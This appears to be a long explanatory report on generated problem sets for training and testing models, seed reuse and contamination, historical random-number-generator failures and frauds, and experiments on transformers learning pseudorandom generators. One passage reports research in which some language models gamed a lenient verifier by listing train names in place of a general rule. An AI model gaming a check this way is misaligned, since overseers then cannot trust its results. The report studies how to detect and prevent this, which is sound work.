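Generated reasoning problems contain patterns that are harder to see. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on logic puzzles written in a fixed form of English. A puzzle might state that Alice is smart and that anyone smart is evil, then ask whether Alice is evil. The hardest required six steps of reasoning. The researchers first constructed a setting of BERT's weights that solves every such puzzle, so any failure would come from what the model learned rather than from a lack of capacity.

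They wrote two generators. The first, Rule-Priority, draws facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. Label-Priority works in the opposite direction, deciding at random which statements will be true and then drawing facts and rules that agree. Both can produce every puzzle in the set, but with different probabilities. The researchers generated 560,000 puzzles with each and set some aside for testing. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

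| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Modified Label-Priority | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

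Each model was nearly perfect on new puzzles from its own generator, but on the other generator's puzzles its accuracy at some depths fell close to the 50% expected by chance. Both generators used the same rules of logic, so a model that had learned those rules should have done well on both. Training on both generators did not solve the problem, because accuracy fell again when the researchers slightly changed one of them.

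One clue the model used was the number of rules in a puzzle. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so puzzles with many rules are more likely to have "true" as the answer. In the Rule-Priority puzzles, the answer was "true" about half the time when there were 38 rules and 92.7% of the time when there were 80.

To confirm that the model relied on the number of rules, Zhang, Li and colleagues discarded puzzles until that number no longer predicted the answer, except in puzzles with more than 80 rules. On this balanced selection, the original model's accuracy on six-step puzzles dropped from 95.5% to 88.3%. A model trained on balanced puzzles scored 68.1% on six-step puzzles from the other generator, compared with 57.3% for the original model. That is still poor, which suggests that other clues remained.

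Removing several clues at once requires generating many extra puzzles. Balancing just one combination (the number of facts, the number of rules and the average rule length) would require generating at least 55.6 times as many puzzles as the researchers wanted to keep. They consider it infeasible to find and remove every such clue.

They also argue that these clues are inherent in logic problems, not faults in a particular data set. They are right about the general tendency, which also appeared when they sampled puzzles uniformly. But the strength of each clue depended on the generator, so guesses tuned to one generator's proportions went wrong on another's. The experiments used only BERT, a small model by current standards. They show that a model can score almost perfectly on fresh cases from one generator and still fail on the same task, but not how often larger models do this.

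### When the answer has to be known in advance

In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) prove that, for a class of hard yes-or-no questions, no fast generator that also supplies correct answers can cover every case.

A question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once, because the route itself proves "yes". The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, as the route question is. Yehuda and colleagues assume that NP and coNP are different, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved. Under this assumption, some networks have no route and no short proof of this.

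Suppose a program uses random bits to produce questions with correct answers, and its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the question's size. Anyone who has the random bits behind a question can rerun the program and confirm that it produces the same question and answer. The bits are therefore a short proof of that answer, whether it is "yes" or "no". If the program could produce every question, every "no" would have a short proof, which contradicts the assumption. So there are questions it can never produce. Those it does produce form a problem that is in both NP and coNP and, under the assumption, is not NP-hard. In this sense the generated data always come from an easier subproblem.

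Yehuda and colleagues illustrate the danger with the database problem of deciding whether one query's results always include another's. They solved a small number of cases with an exact but slow program, then made 99 altered versions of each with the same answer. A neural network trained on this data reached 94.2% accuracy on 500,000 unseen cases made by the same procedure. Its accuracy was lower on a complete set of 537 million small cases, where always answering "no" would have scored over 90%. It was lower still on a balanced set of large cases. The researchers write that they might have remained convinced that the network had learned the task if they had tested it only on data from their own generator.

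The theorem concerns the training data and leaves open whether neural networks can solve NP-hard problems. Yehuda and colleagues say that a network might learn such a problem from a large, accurately labelled training set if someone could obtain one. An "easier" problem can also still be hard. A yes-or-no version of factoring large numbers belongs to both NP and coNP, and much of cryptography relies on its being hard. As a worst case, Yehuda and colleagues construct an artificial NP-hard problem for which the first bit of almost every generated question gives away the answer.

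The result also does not cover questions of a fixed size, which a slow, exact program may be able to label, as it did for the 537 million small cases. It does not explain the BERT failure either, because a simple program solves those logic puzzles quickly and both generators could produce all of them. That failure came from how often each kind of puzzle appeared.

Finally, the theorem covers only generators that supply answers. In reinforcement learning, a verifier can check a proposed route even if nobody knew one beforehand. Zeng and colleagues use this difference between solving and checking in some of their tasks, so the theorem doesn't directly limit those tasks. Their generators could still favour some kinds of problem over others.

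### Generated tasks for language models

By 2025, developers were using generated problems on a large scale to train language models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) present more than 100 problem generators in *REASONING GYM*, for tasks ranging from algebra to games, and write that procedural generation "eliminates memorization concerns by ensuring that no two generated instances are identical".

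Generating levels or problems by program does not always prevent memorisation, because different seeds can produce the same puzzle. *RLiD* (2026), which introduces a method for training language-model agents, checked its own puzzle data and found that 65,535 training seeds produced only 21,495 different boards. The benchmark used separate seeds, but the training seeds had also produced 104 of its 124 different boards. The developers then filtered out exact matches, rejecting 4,828 of 5,881 candidates (82%). Of the 1,024 puzzles in the resulting set, 728 were still rotations or reflections of training boards.

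Scores fell on the filtered set, but the developers caution that the drop can't be attributed to memorisation alone, because the filtered set also contained rarer kinds of board. Rerunning a test with fresh seeds is therefore informative only if the new seeds produce new cases. Comparing the finished puzzles, including rotated and reflected copies, is a better check than comparing seed numbers.

Default settings can also limit how many different problems people use. An example in Reasoning Gym's README creates a data set with seed 42. The page *reasoning gym env*, which documents a training library's connection to Reasoning Gym, lists a default seed of 0, with 1,000 training examples and 100 evaluation examples. A generator may be able to produce a practically unlimited number of problems, but everyone who keeps these defaults and uses the same software version should get the same ones.

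Models often transfer what they learn from generated tasks to other tasks, though unevenly. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on one category of problems and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on algebra slightly lowered its score on visual puzzles. After training on generated mathematics, the model gained 9.7 percentage points on MATH, a set of competition problems written by people. It gained only 0.5 points, within the margin of error, on GSM8K, which contains school word problems. A Llama model of similar size gained 1.1 points on MATH.

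Memorised answers could not produce gains across categories like these. Some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format, which the training also rewarded. The experiments changed both the task and the generator, so they don't repeat the test that BERT failed, in which only the generator changed.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied how much the test problems differed from the training problems. They used 40 generators of mathematics problems and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems at a time. On Zebra Logic, a type of deduction puzzle, accuracy rose by 61 points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles from the same template. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. The gains mostly did not carry over to problems that combined two skills the model had learned separately. On problems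 that looked familiar but needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. Training made the model worse at the unfamiliar version of one task, finding the rank of a matrix.

One response is to hold back whole generators, so the test contains kinds of problem the model never trained on. Zeng and colleagues built 400 generators with matching verifiers and set 50 aside at random, drawing 50 test problems from each. Accuracy on these problems rose consistently as they trained on more of the other generators. In a separate experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 and tested it on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic. Its average score rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's earlier training instead raised the score by 0.49 points, despite using more than three times the computing power.

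The number of generators thus seems to matter for new kinds of problem in the way the number of levels mattered in Procgen. The 50 held-out generators came from the same team as the rest and may share design habits, so the outside benchmarks are more independent evidence. Improvement on those benchmarks was real but modest.

A verifier that is too lenient can reward the wrong behaviour even when the problem and its generator are new. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule that separated them, such as "trains with a red car go east". The usual verifier checked only whether the rule classified the listed trains correctly, so some models passed by listing the eastbound trains by name. This reward hacking requires no memory of earlier problems, because a model can write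 a new list for each puzzle.

Helff and colleagues detected it by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. A real rule still works after this change, so the check exposes answers that only list the old names. GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models tested, 458 of the 498 cases occurred in the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which were not trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, produced none.

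That comparison alone can't establish the cause, because the models differ in many ways. The researchers therefore trained two identical models, changing only the verifier. With the usual verifier, the model increasingly gave answers that failed when the objects were renamed. With a verifier that renamed the objects before checking, such answers stayed close to zero throughout training. Changing the verifier therefore removed a shortcut that new puzzles alone had not prevented, though all of this evidence comes from one family of train puzzles.

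## What do broken random number generators in security show?

A broken random number generator in security software can produce numbers that look random but leave an attacker few possibilities to check. Such flaws can last for months or years because the software keeps working and no single output looks wrong. Researchers have studied these failures in detail because cryptographic keys, password resets and online card games all depend on numbers that outsiders can't guess.

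### The poker shuffle

The online card room PlanetPoker published its shuffling algorithm to show players that its games were fair. Arkin, Hill and colleagues (1999), a group of software-security specialists who played online poker, read it and found that they could work out every player's cards. A real deck has about 2^226 possible orders. The software could produce far fewer, and each further fact about it shortened the list:

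| What an observer knows | Possible shuffles | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the deck has 52 cards | 8 × 10^67 | 226 |
| The generator takes a 32-bit seed | 4.3 billion | 32 |
| The seed is the number of milliseconds since midnight | 86.4 million | 26 |
| The approximate time on the server's clock | about 200,000 | 18 |

The program chose a new seed before every shuffle, so each deck came from this short list. The game was Texas Hold'em, in which a player sees five cards after the first round of betting: two of their own and three that the dealer turns face up. Five cards can be dealt from a deck in about 312 million orders, so with 200,000 candidate shuffles, the chance that a wrong one matches all five is about 1 in 1,600. A desktop computer of the time could check 2 million seeds a minute, so the search took seconds, with three rounds of betting still to come.

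The algorithm also had a flaw that a better seed would not have fixed. It swapped each card in turn with a card from anywhere in the deck. With three cards, this gives 27 equally likely sequences of swaps but only six possible orders. Since 27 is not divisible by six, some orders must come up more often than others. Arkin and colleagues thought this bias could give a patient gambler an edge, whereas the predictable seed broke the game completely.

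ASF Software, which made the program, changed the algorithm after the group contacted it. Arkin and colleagues did not conclude that the company should have kept the algorithm secret, since secrecy would not have fixed it. A good shuffler needs to produce a fair spread of cards from a seed that players can't determine. It doesn't need to be able to produce all 2^226 orders, as Arkin and colleagues pointed out, because real games will only ever use a tiny fraction of them.

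### Debian's missing entropy

The poker program was badly designed from the start, whereas the developers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, accidentally broke a well-designed generator. It was part of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The generator collects unpredictable data from the computer, mixes it into a pool and derives random numbers from the pool.

In 2006 a Debian maintainer tried to silence warnings from a tool that looks for programming errors. Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, explains that two almost identical lines of code caused the warnings. One line was optional, but the other was needed to mix new data into the pool. The maintainer asked on the OpenSSL developers' mailing list whether he could remove both, received two replies in favour, and removed them.

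After that, almost nothing varied except the process ID, a number that the operating system gives each running program, which had 32,768 possible values (15 bits). *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) also allowed for differences between types of computer and versions of the software, and counted 294,912 possible keys of each size (about 18 bits). Listing every possible key was supposed to be impossible, but an attacker could generate the full set in hours or days and look up the private key of any affected server.

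According to the official advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), the faulty version entered Debian on 17 September 2006. Debian announced the flaw almost 20 months later, on 13 May 2008, and credited Luciano Bello with the discovery. Readers' comments below Cox's article say that Bello found it by chance, when he needed a large supply of prime numbers and kept getting duplicates. Someone else may have found the flaw first. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) describes coming across it nearly a year before the announcement and not reporting it.

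Cox could not think of any randomness test on a single running program that would have caught the flaw. Each program's output looked fine by itself, but two people running the same program had a good chance of getting the same output. The process ID made this harder to spot, and Cox thinks someone would have noticed much sooner if every program had produced identical numbers. The *RLiD* developers found the duplicates among their puzzle boards in a similar way, by comparing finished cases across many seeds.

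Keys that the broken version of OpenSSL had generated stayed weak after OpenSSL was fixed. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months later, 30% of the servers that had been vulnerable at the start still were. Some of the companies that certify servers' keys had kept issuing certificates for weak ones. In *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, Böck (2024) checked 355,055 published keys that mail servers use to sign email and found that 855 still came from the broken generator. They included keys for well-known technology companies, and anyone who looked up the private key could forge a valid signature. Test sets have the same problem, because cases made with a bad seed stay predictable after someone fixes the program that made them.

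### Ordinary generators in web software

Security can fail even when a generator works as designed. PHP, a programming language for websites, included the Mersenne Twister and other general-purpose generators that were never designed to be cryptographically secure. Argyros and Kiayias (2012), in *I Forgot Your Password*, audited popular PHP programs and found that many used these generators to create temporary passwords and the secret codes in password-reset links. Anyone who could predict the codes could take over other people's accounts, including administrators'.

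Many of the attacks relied on short seeds. Joomla, a program for managing websites, created a secret key of 16 letters and digits. About 5 × 10^28 such keys exist, but Joomla's function could produce only 2^32 of them, or 4.3 billion. Argyros and Kiayias could search all 2^32 seeds in the wiki software MediaWiki in about 70 minutes on a laptop. The online-shop program Zen Cart seeded its generator from the microsecond part of the clock, so it could create at most a million different new passwords, no matter how long and complicated they looked.

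Other attacks worked out the generator's state from its outputs, so a longer seed would not have stopped them. Visitors to the websites saw only characters or digits derived from those outputs, but these revealed enough of each number for the attacks to work. The researchers needed about 1,100 requests and half an hour to attack the forum software Phorum on a Windows server. Another forum program, MyBB, disguised its outputs with a secret number, but it used the same number for every character of a code, which let attackers remove the disguise in some configurations.

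Cryptographers already knew that these generators were unsafe for secrets, whereas Debian's fault had been hidden. Argyros and Kiayias suggest that PHP's developers were slow to act partly because hardly anyone had published a working attack. They proposed adding a secure generator to the core of the language, but the PHP team replied that it would take too much work and recommended an existing function that depended on OpenSSL. Three years later, Powers and Leigh (2015) made a similar proposal in *Easy User-land CSPRNG*, and PHP 7.0 adopted it.

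Searching for a seed also gets easier over time. In 1999, Arkin and colleagues expected a 64-bit seed to resist almost any exhaustive search. By 2012, according to Argyros and Kiayias, graphics cards worth about $750 could compute up to 2^32 simple hash functions a second. If checking a seed takes one such computation, searching 2^64 seeds would take 136 years on that equipment, or about 50 days on a thousand times as much. If evaluators plan to reuse a test for years, its seed needs to be long enough to resist a search by future computers.

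### A standard with a possible trapdoor

The standards bodies NIST, ANSI and ISO approved the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) for cryptography. Its standard specified two constants, both points on an elliptic curve. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain in *Dual EC* that the designer could easily have chosen points with a secret numerical relation that made all the outputs predictable. Someone who knew the relation could calculate the generator's state from an output, while this calculation should be infeasible for everyone else.

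With a trapdoor like this, the number of possible outputs depends on what the observer knows. A long random seed gives Dual EC an enormous number of possible outputs for an ordinary observer, but someone who knows the secret number can narrow them to essentially one continuation after seeing a short stretch of output. This fits Blum and Micali's account of randomness as relative to an observer's resources, since the secret number is such a resource.

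Cryptographers raised doubts about Dual EC by 2005, before the final standard came out, as Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) recount in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*. The security company RSA nevertheless made Dual EC the default generator in its BSAFE library. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden described a programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA) to insert weaknesses into encryption standards. Bernstein and colleagues say the leaks indicated that Dual EC was part of this programme. NIST eventually removed Dual EC from its recommendations, citing concern that attackers might be able to predict its output, and the controversy led it to review how it develops standards. The evidence that the NSA held the secret number for the standard's own constants is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has publicly produced that number.

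Small details affected how useful the trapdoor would have been. *Dual EC DRBG*, a website about the research on the algorithm, explains that the June 2006 version was hard to exploit if a program mixed in additional input as it ran. A step added in March 2007 removed this obstacle. Cryptographers had noticed the step, but they did not realise until January 2014 that it was a late addition. According to the site, the difficulty of an attack also depended on how much output a product exposed, what else it mixed in, and how often it reseeded the generator.

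### The Hot Lotto fraud

An insider can plant a weakness without relying on a standard or advanced mathematics. Eddie Tipton, who headed information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, secretly added code to the random number generators that the association supplied and ran for several US lotteries. On a few dates each year, if certain other conditions held, the code replaced the unpredictable seed with one that Tipton could calculate beforehand, leaving him with a short list of likely winning numbers. The generators worked normally on all other days, so a test then would have found nothing wrong.

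The first draw Tipton rigged took place in 2005. He came under suspicion because of a Hot Lotto ticket, bought in December 2010 and worth more than $14 million. Representatives of the buyer tried to claim the prize just before it expired but would not say who the buyer was. In 2014 investigators released video from the shop that had sold the ticket, and people who knew Tipton recognised him. Examiners later found the hidden code on a machine that had run a 2007 draw in Wisconsin. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017. The unusual claim, not the numbers drawn, led to his identification about nine years after the first rigged draw.

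### Distorting a robustness guarantee

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson applied the idea of a tampered generator to machine learning. They targeted randomised smoothing, a way of guaranteeing that small changes to an input will not alter a classifier's decision. Without such a guarantee, an attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it imperceptibly.

Randomised smoothing makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and has the classifier label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. If it wins by a large margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the original picture smaller than a certain distance can overturn the result. This distance is called the certified radius:

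R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label under noise, and p_B is that of the second most common. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal distribution. If σ is 0.25, p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, the radius is 0.32. If p_A rises to 99% and p_B falls to 1%, the radius is 0.58. In practice the software estimates these probabilities from a sample and uses a lower bound for p_A, so that the guarantee fails with a probability of at most, say, 0.1%.

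The theorem assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution. If it doesn't, the formula still gives a number, but the guarantee no longer holds. Dahiya and colleagues altered NumPy's PCG-64 so that the noise deviated slightly from a normal distribution. In one version they changed the bit that sets each noise value's sign, which made the noise lopsided. In another they made small values too common. They then certified 500 small colour images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

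| Noise | Pictures with radius more than 1.5 times too large | Largest overstatement | Frequency tests passed, of 1,000 | Normality test (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | – | 991 | 0.203 |
| Lopsided, strongest setting | 28% | 81 times | 0 | below 0.001 |
| Lopsided, mildest setting | 9% | 18 times | 299 | below 0.001 |
| Too many small values, strongest | 26% | 41 times | 0 | below 0.001 |
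| Too many small values, mildest | 7% | 6 times | 309 | 0.045 |

The percentages cover only pictures that received the same label with and without tampering. If the radius is overstated, a user will trust the classifier against changes that can fool it. Dahiya and colleagues cite earlier work on a larger set of pictures, in which the chance of finding a successful attack was 17% at 1.5 times the true radius and 53% at twice the true radius. A third way of distorting the noise, which made small values too rare, had little effect.

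The factor of 81 is the highest value for any single picture, and such extremes are easiest to reach when the true vote is nearly tied. For example, if the true vote is 51% to 49% and bad noise turns it into 95% to 5%, the radius grows by a factor of about 66. The factor of 81 also comes from the setting that is easiest to detect. A simple frequency test, which checks whether ones and zeros are equally common, rejected that generator in all 1,000 trials on samples of a million bits. Under NIST's guidance, a good generator should pass at least 980.

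The mild settings are more worrying. Their pass rates fell noticeably only on samples of more than 100,000 bits, while NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for the relevant tests. The mildest version with too many small values also passed a normality test on 5,000 noise values at NIST's usual threshold of 0.01. Watching the classifier's accuracy would not have revealed any of the altered generators. Dahiya and colleagues add that NIST's full set of tests takes hours to run, so constant checking is impractical.

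This attack only requires shifting the overall distribution of the random numbers, not predicting the next one. A cryptographic generator would not rule it out, because an attacker could tamper with the later step that turns uniform random numbers into normally distributed ones. Accidents can have similar effects. Differential privacy protects personal data by adding noise, and Dahiya and colleagues mention a 2012 discovery that ordinary computer arithmetic slightly distorted this noise, which broke the privacy guarantee.

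Attackers can also exploit the order of the training data, because training relies on random batches to represent the whole set fairly. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker who controls only this order can slow a model's learning, undo it, or teach the model behaviour of the attacker's choosing. The attacker does not alter any examples, so someone inspecting the data would find nothing wrong. When Dahiya and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023, they knew of only one other attack on a model through its randomness. That attack manipulated the random changes that training software makes to its examples.

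### What carries over to AI testing

In all these cases a human attacker, not the model, exploits the weak randomness. The classifier in the smoothing experiment gained nothing from the bad noise and could not influence it. These cases are therefore evidence of how randomness fails, but they do not show that an AI system will exploit the failure. Unlike a human attacker, an agent in training does not need a plan to exploit a pattern. In Ellefsen's experiment, evolution favored networks that used the alternation of food and poison because they scored higher. Researchers have separately tested whether a neural network can learn a generator from its outputs.

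An evaluator can often withhold the raw random numbers, the seed and the remaining cases until the test is over, whereas the poker site had to show players some of the cards while they were still betting, and a website has to send each user a code. Limited exposure made some attacks harder. Yilek and colleagues found that an attacker would struggle to predict a busy web server's random numbers even with Debian's flaw, because each connection changed the generator's state and the attacker could not see every connection.

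But hiding the raw numbers gives little protection when the seed is short. The poker players could work out the rest of the deck from five cards, without seeing the generator's output. The first few cases of a test may reveal the rest in the same way.

Evaluators also reuse their material much more. A shuffled deck is used for one hand and a reset code for one login, but a benchmark may be used for years. Suppose an evaluator has a pool of 1,000 questions and draws 100 for each test with a perfect random source. Nobody can predict the next draw, yet after 20 tests about 88% of the pool will have appeared at least once. If a developer has kept those questions and trained a model on them, the training data will already include most of the next test's questions.

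## Can neural networks learn a generator from its output?

Neural networks can learn small generators that were not designed to be secure, if they first train on a large number of sequences from generators of the same kind. None of the published results described here shows a network predicting the output of a sound cryptographic generator.

An AI system might also predict random numbers without that kind of dedicated training. A general-purpose language model might spot the pattern in a list of numbers in its prompt, or write an ordinary program that recovers the generator's seed or state. Evidence that one of these three methods works is weak evidence that the others do, and most of the laboratory experiments concern dedicated training.

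### Linear congruential generators

Tao and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next number from a linear congruential generator. A transformer bases each prediction on the earlier items in the sequence, called its context. The researchers tested the transformers on generators whose multiplier and added constant had not appeared in training, so the networks couldn't recall the answer and had to infer the rule from the context.

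A tiny network was enough when the divisor, or modulus, was the same in training and testing. For a modulus of 2,048, the researchers trained a single-layer transformer on 100,000 sequences. Separate two-layer networks, one for each power of two from 2^16 to 2^32, reached 100% accuracy when given enough numbers. The required context grew roughly with the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 16 times larger needed only about twice as many numbers. At 2^32, multipliers chosen for their statistical quality made early predictions less accurate, but the network still reached 100% with the same amount of context.

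Predicting sequences with an unfamiliar modulus was harder and required at least three layers. A six-layer network trained on 32,768 different moduli could predict sequences with new moduli up to 2^16. The researchers measured how much context this network needed to reach 60% accuracy, which is far above chance but below the 100% they used for a fixed modulus.

Early in training, the networks could only continue sequences that had already started to repeat within the context, which takes nothing more than copying. Later, they quite suddenly became able to predict longer sequences, and at the same time began to succeed on the test generators.

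### Predicting one digit at a time

Tao and colleagues examined the trained networks and found that they had learned to factorise the modulus and treat each number as a set of digits. For a modulus of 2,048 (2^11), the digits are binary. The method works because the lowest digits repeat after only a few steps.

The toy generator from the first section, x(t+1) = 5x(t) + 3 mod 16, shows how this helps. Its first eight outputs are 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and 12. To predict the ninth, one can look back eight places to the 7, which is 0111 in binary. The lowest three digits repeat every eight steps, so they will again be 111. The highest digit always flips after eight steps, so it changes from 0 to 1. This gives 1111, or 15, which is correct.

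With less context, fewer digits can be copied:

| Outputs seen | Number to look back to | Digits that can be copied | Actual next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 (0111) | the last one: 1 | 1 (0001) |
| 4 | 7 (0111) | the last two: 11 | 11 (1011) |
| 8 | 7 (0111) | the last three: 111 | 15 (1111) |

The network's accuracy rose in the same pattern, with jumps at positions 2, 4, 8 and later powers of two. At each position, it attended most strongly to the number 2^k places back, for the largest k the context allowed, and copied the lowest k digits. It computed the higher digits from several other positions. When the researchers hid everything except the position that received the most attention, the network still copied the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones.

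If the modulus is unknown, the network also has to estimate it. Tao and colleagues found a component that attended to the largest numbers seen so far, which set a lower limit on the modulus. In the toy sequence, the ninth output is 15, so the modulus must be at least 16. When the researchers replaced this component's signal with one from a sequence whose modulus was 1,024, the network often predicted numbers below 1,024, although the real modulus was 2,048.

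Other components specialised in particular prime factors. For the modulus 2,352, which is 2^4 × 3 × 7^2, switching off the component for the factor 7 destroyed the network's ability to predict the base-7 digits and did less damage to its predictions of the other digits. It is still unclear how the network calculates the higher digits when the modulus is unfamiliar.

These interventions are good evidence that the networks learned a general method rather than memorizing sequences. They also show that the method depends on each digit repeating in a regular cycle. The researchers tested only sequences that pass through every possible value before repeating, and the digits in such sequences always have these cycles. A generator that hides the cycles should be harder to learn.

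### What a permuted generator hides

Permuted congruential generators (PCGs), the family that includes NumPy's default generator, are designed to hide the cycles. A PCG runs a linear congruential generator internally, but scrambles each state and outputs only part of the result.

Leaving out digits removes the most obvious pattern, the alternation between odd and even numbers. If the toy generator gave only the top two of its four binary digits, its outputs would begin 1, 1, 0, 2, 2, 2, 1, 3. Each output could come from any of four states, but the pattern in the lowest binary digit would still repeat every eight steps.

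The scrambling deals with this remaining weakness. In the variant that NumPy uses, the generator combines the upper half of the state with the lower half, then rotates the digits of the result by an amount that depends on the top few digits of the state. As a result, every digit of the output takes as long to repeat as the whole state.

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) tested whether transformers could learn these generators anyway. They used 16-bit states and 8-bit outputs, so a random guess had a 1 in 256 chance of being right. They trained on about a million sequences from each type of generator and tested on multipliers and added constants not used in training.

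One network trained on four types of generator, three of them PCGs and one a linear congruential generator with its low digits removed. After seeing 512 outputs of a new sequence, it predicted the next with over 90% accuracy for every type. Networks that trained on only one type were nearly perfect after 128 outputs. The combined network also had to identify the type of generator, and its internal activity distinguished all four types by the 128th output.

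When Tao and Barkeshli cut each output of a linear congruential generator to a single bit, a network still predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy of the PCG networks also jumped at powers of two, so the scrambling seems to preserve some regularity from the underlying generator, though the researchers have not worked out exactly what it is.

### How far this extends

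The generators in these experiments are tiny. The largest that Tao and Barkeshli tested had a 22-bit state, and a network reached about 93% accuracy on it after 1,279 outputs. Across their experiments, the number of outputs needed for 90% accuracy was about half the square root of the number of possible states.

NumPy's generator has a 128-bit state. If the same trend continued that far, which nobody has tested, a network would need about 2^63 outputs, or 9 × 10^18. A computer producing a billion numbers a second would take nearly 300 years to supply them. When Tao and Barkeshli required only accuracy a fixed multiple above chance, the number of outputs needed was smaller and grew roughly with the cube root of the number of states. That would still mean trillions of outputs for NumPy's generator, but the lower standard matters because a system could benefit from predictions only somewhat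 better than chance.

Training becomes a problem sooner. With a 20-bit state, a network that started from random weights reached only 4% accuracy at the 640th output after 75,000 training steps. Tao and Barkeshli got past this with a curriculum, which means starting with easier examples. They started from the weights of a network that had learned an 18-bit generator, and at first took 1% of the training sequences from that smaller generator, gradually reducing the share to zero. Accuracy at the same position rose to 97%.

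The curriculum helps because the network has to learn a useful way to represent the numbers before its deeper layers can improve. Tao and Barkeshli found that networks trained on NumPy's type of PCG grouped numbers by how many zeros they contained in binary and how those zeros were arranged in runs. Rotating the binary digits doesn't change these features, so the grouping suits a generator that rotates its output. The same groups appeared at every generator size, so a network can learn them on a small generator and reuse them on a larger one.

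Tao and Barkeshli say their task goes beyond published classical attacks, because those attacks require knowing the generator's multiplier and modulus. That difference is real, but trying every possibility is also practical at these sizes. They estimate that searching all multipliers, added constants and seeds for a 16-bit state takes about 4 trillion simple operations, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds.

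For a 22-bit state, their formulas give about 10^17 operations for the search and roughly 10^19 for training the network. The trained network needs fewer than 10^11 operations for each new sequence, so it would require less total computation than the search only after about a hundred sequences.

### The Mersenne Twister claims

The Mersenne Twister has a state of 624 numbers. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) proves that a transformer with 17 layers could reproduce the generator if the network wrote out the intermediate steps. The proof constructs suitable weights by hand, so it shows that such a network can exist, but not that training would produce one.

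Li and Zeng's experiments are much less convincing. They reduced the generator's 32-bit outputs to 8, 12 or 16 bits and trained a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The sequences contained only 256 numbers in the 8-bit case and 4,096 in the others. They report nearly perfect accuracy on the training data, but a network of that design has about 124 million weights, so it could memorise a few thousand numbers.

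In the 8-bit case, there was hardly anything else to learn. The Mersenne Twister computes each new number in its state from those 624, 623 and 227 places earlier, so a sequence of 256 numbers is too short for this rule to connect any of them.

Li and Zeng also report a prediction attack in which a transformer guessed 8-bit and 12-bit outputs with 70% to 80% accuracy. Random guessing would get an 8-bit number right 0.4% of the time. They do not say which seeds they used or how they kept the test numbers separate from the training numbers, so the network could have memorised the numbers. The result would be remarkable if the test numbers came from seeds the network had never encountered, but as reported it is weak evidence that the network learned the generator.

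In another experiment, Li and Zeng used a trained transformer as a generator and ran 15 NIST statistical tests on its output. They report passing 11 with versions of the network saved at training accuracies between 0.63 and 0.89. This count is unclear because they name four tests that the generator failed, but also write that a fifth, the block frequency test, fell below the threshold.

They attribute one failure to the network reproducing patterns from its training data. A network that partly replays Mersenne Twister numbers should pass many of the tests, because the original numbers have good statistical properties. Output can pass these tests and still be predictable, like the digits of pi discussed earlier.

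### Classical methods are already better

People were breaking random number generators long before neural networks could. The computer scientist Lemire (2017) cites a 1977 article by J. Reeds on cracking a generator, and a later series of blog posts that broke Java's default generator and the Mersenne Twister.

The difference in effort between training a network and recovering the state directly is clearest for xorshift128, a simple generator that computes each number from the previous four. In *Cracking Random Number Generators using Machine Learning*, Hassan (2021) trained a neural network that predicted the generator's output with 100% accuracy without knowing the seed. In *Recovering the state of xorshift128*, Cook (2026) predicted the output with a few lines of code and no training. The last four outputs are the generator's state, so he copied them into the generator and ran it.

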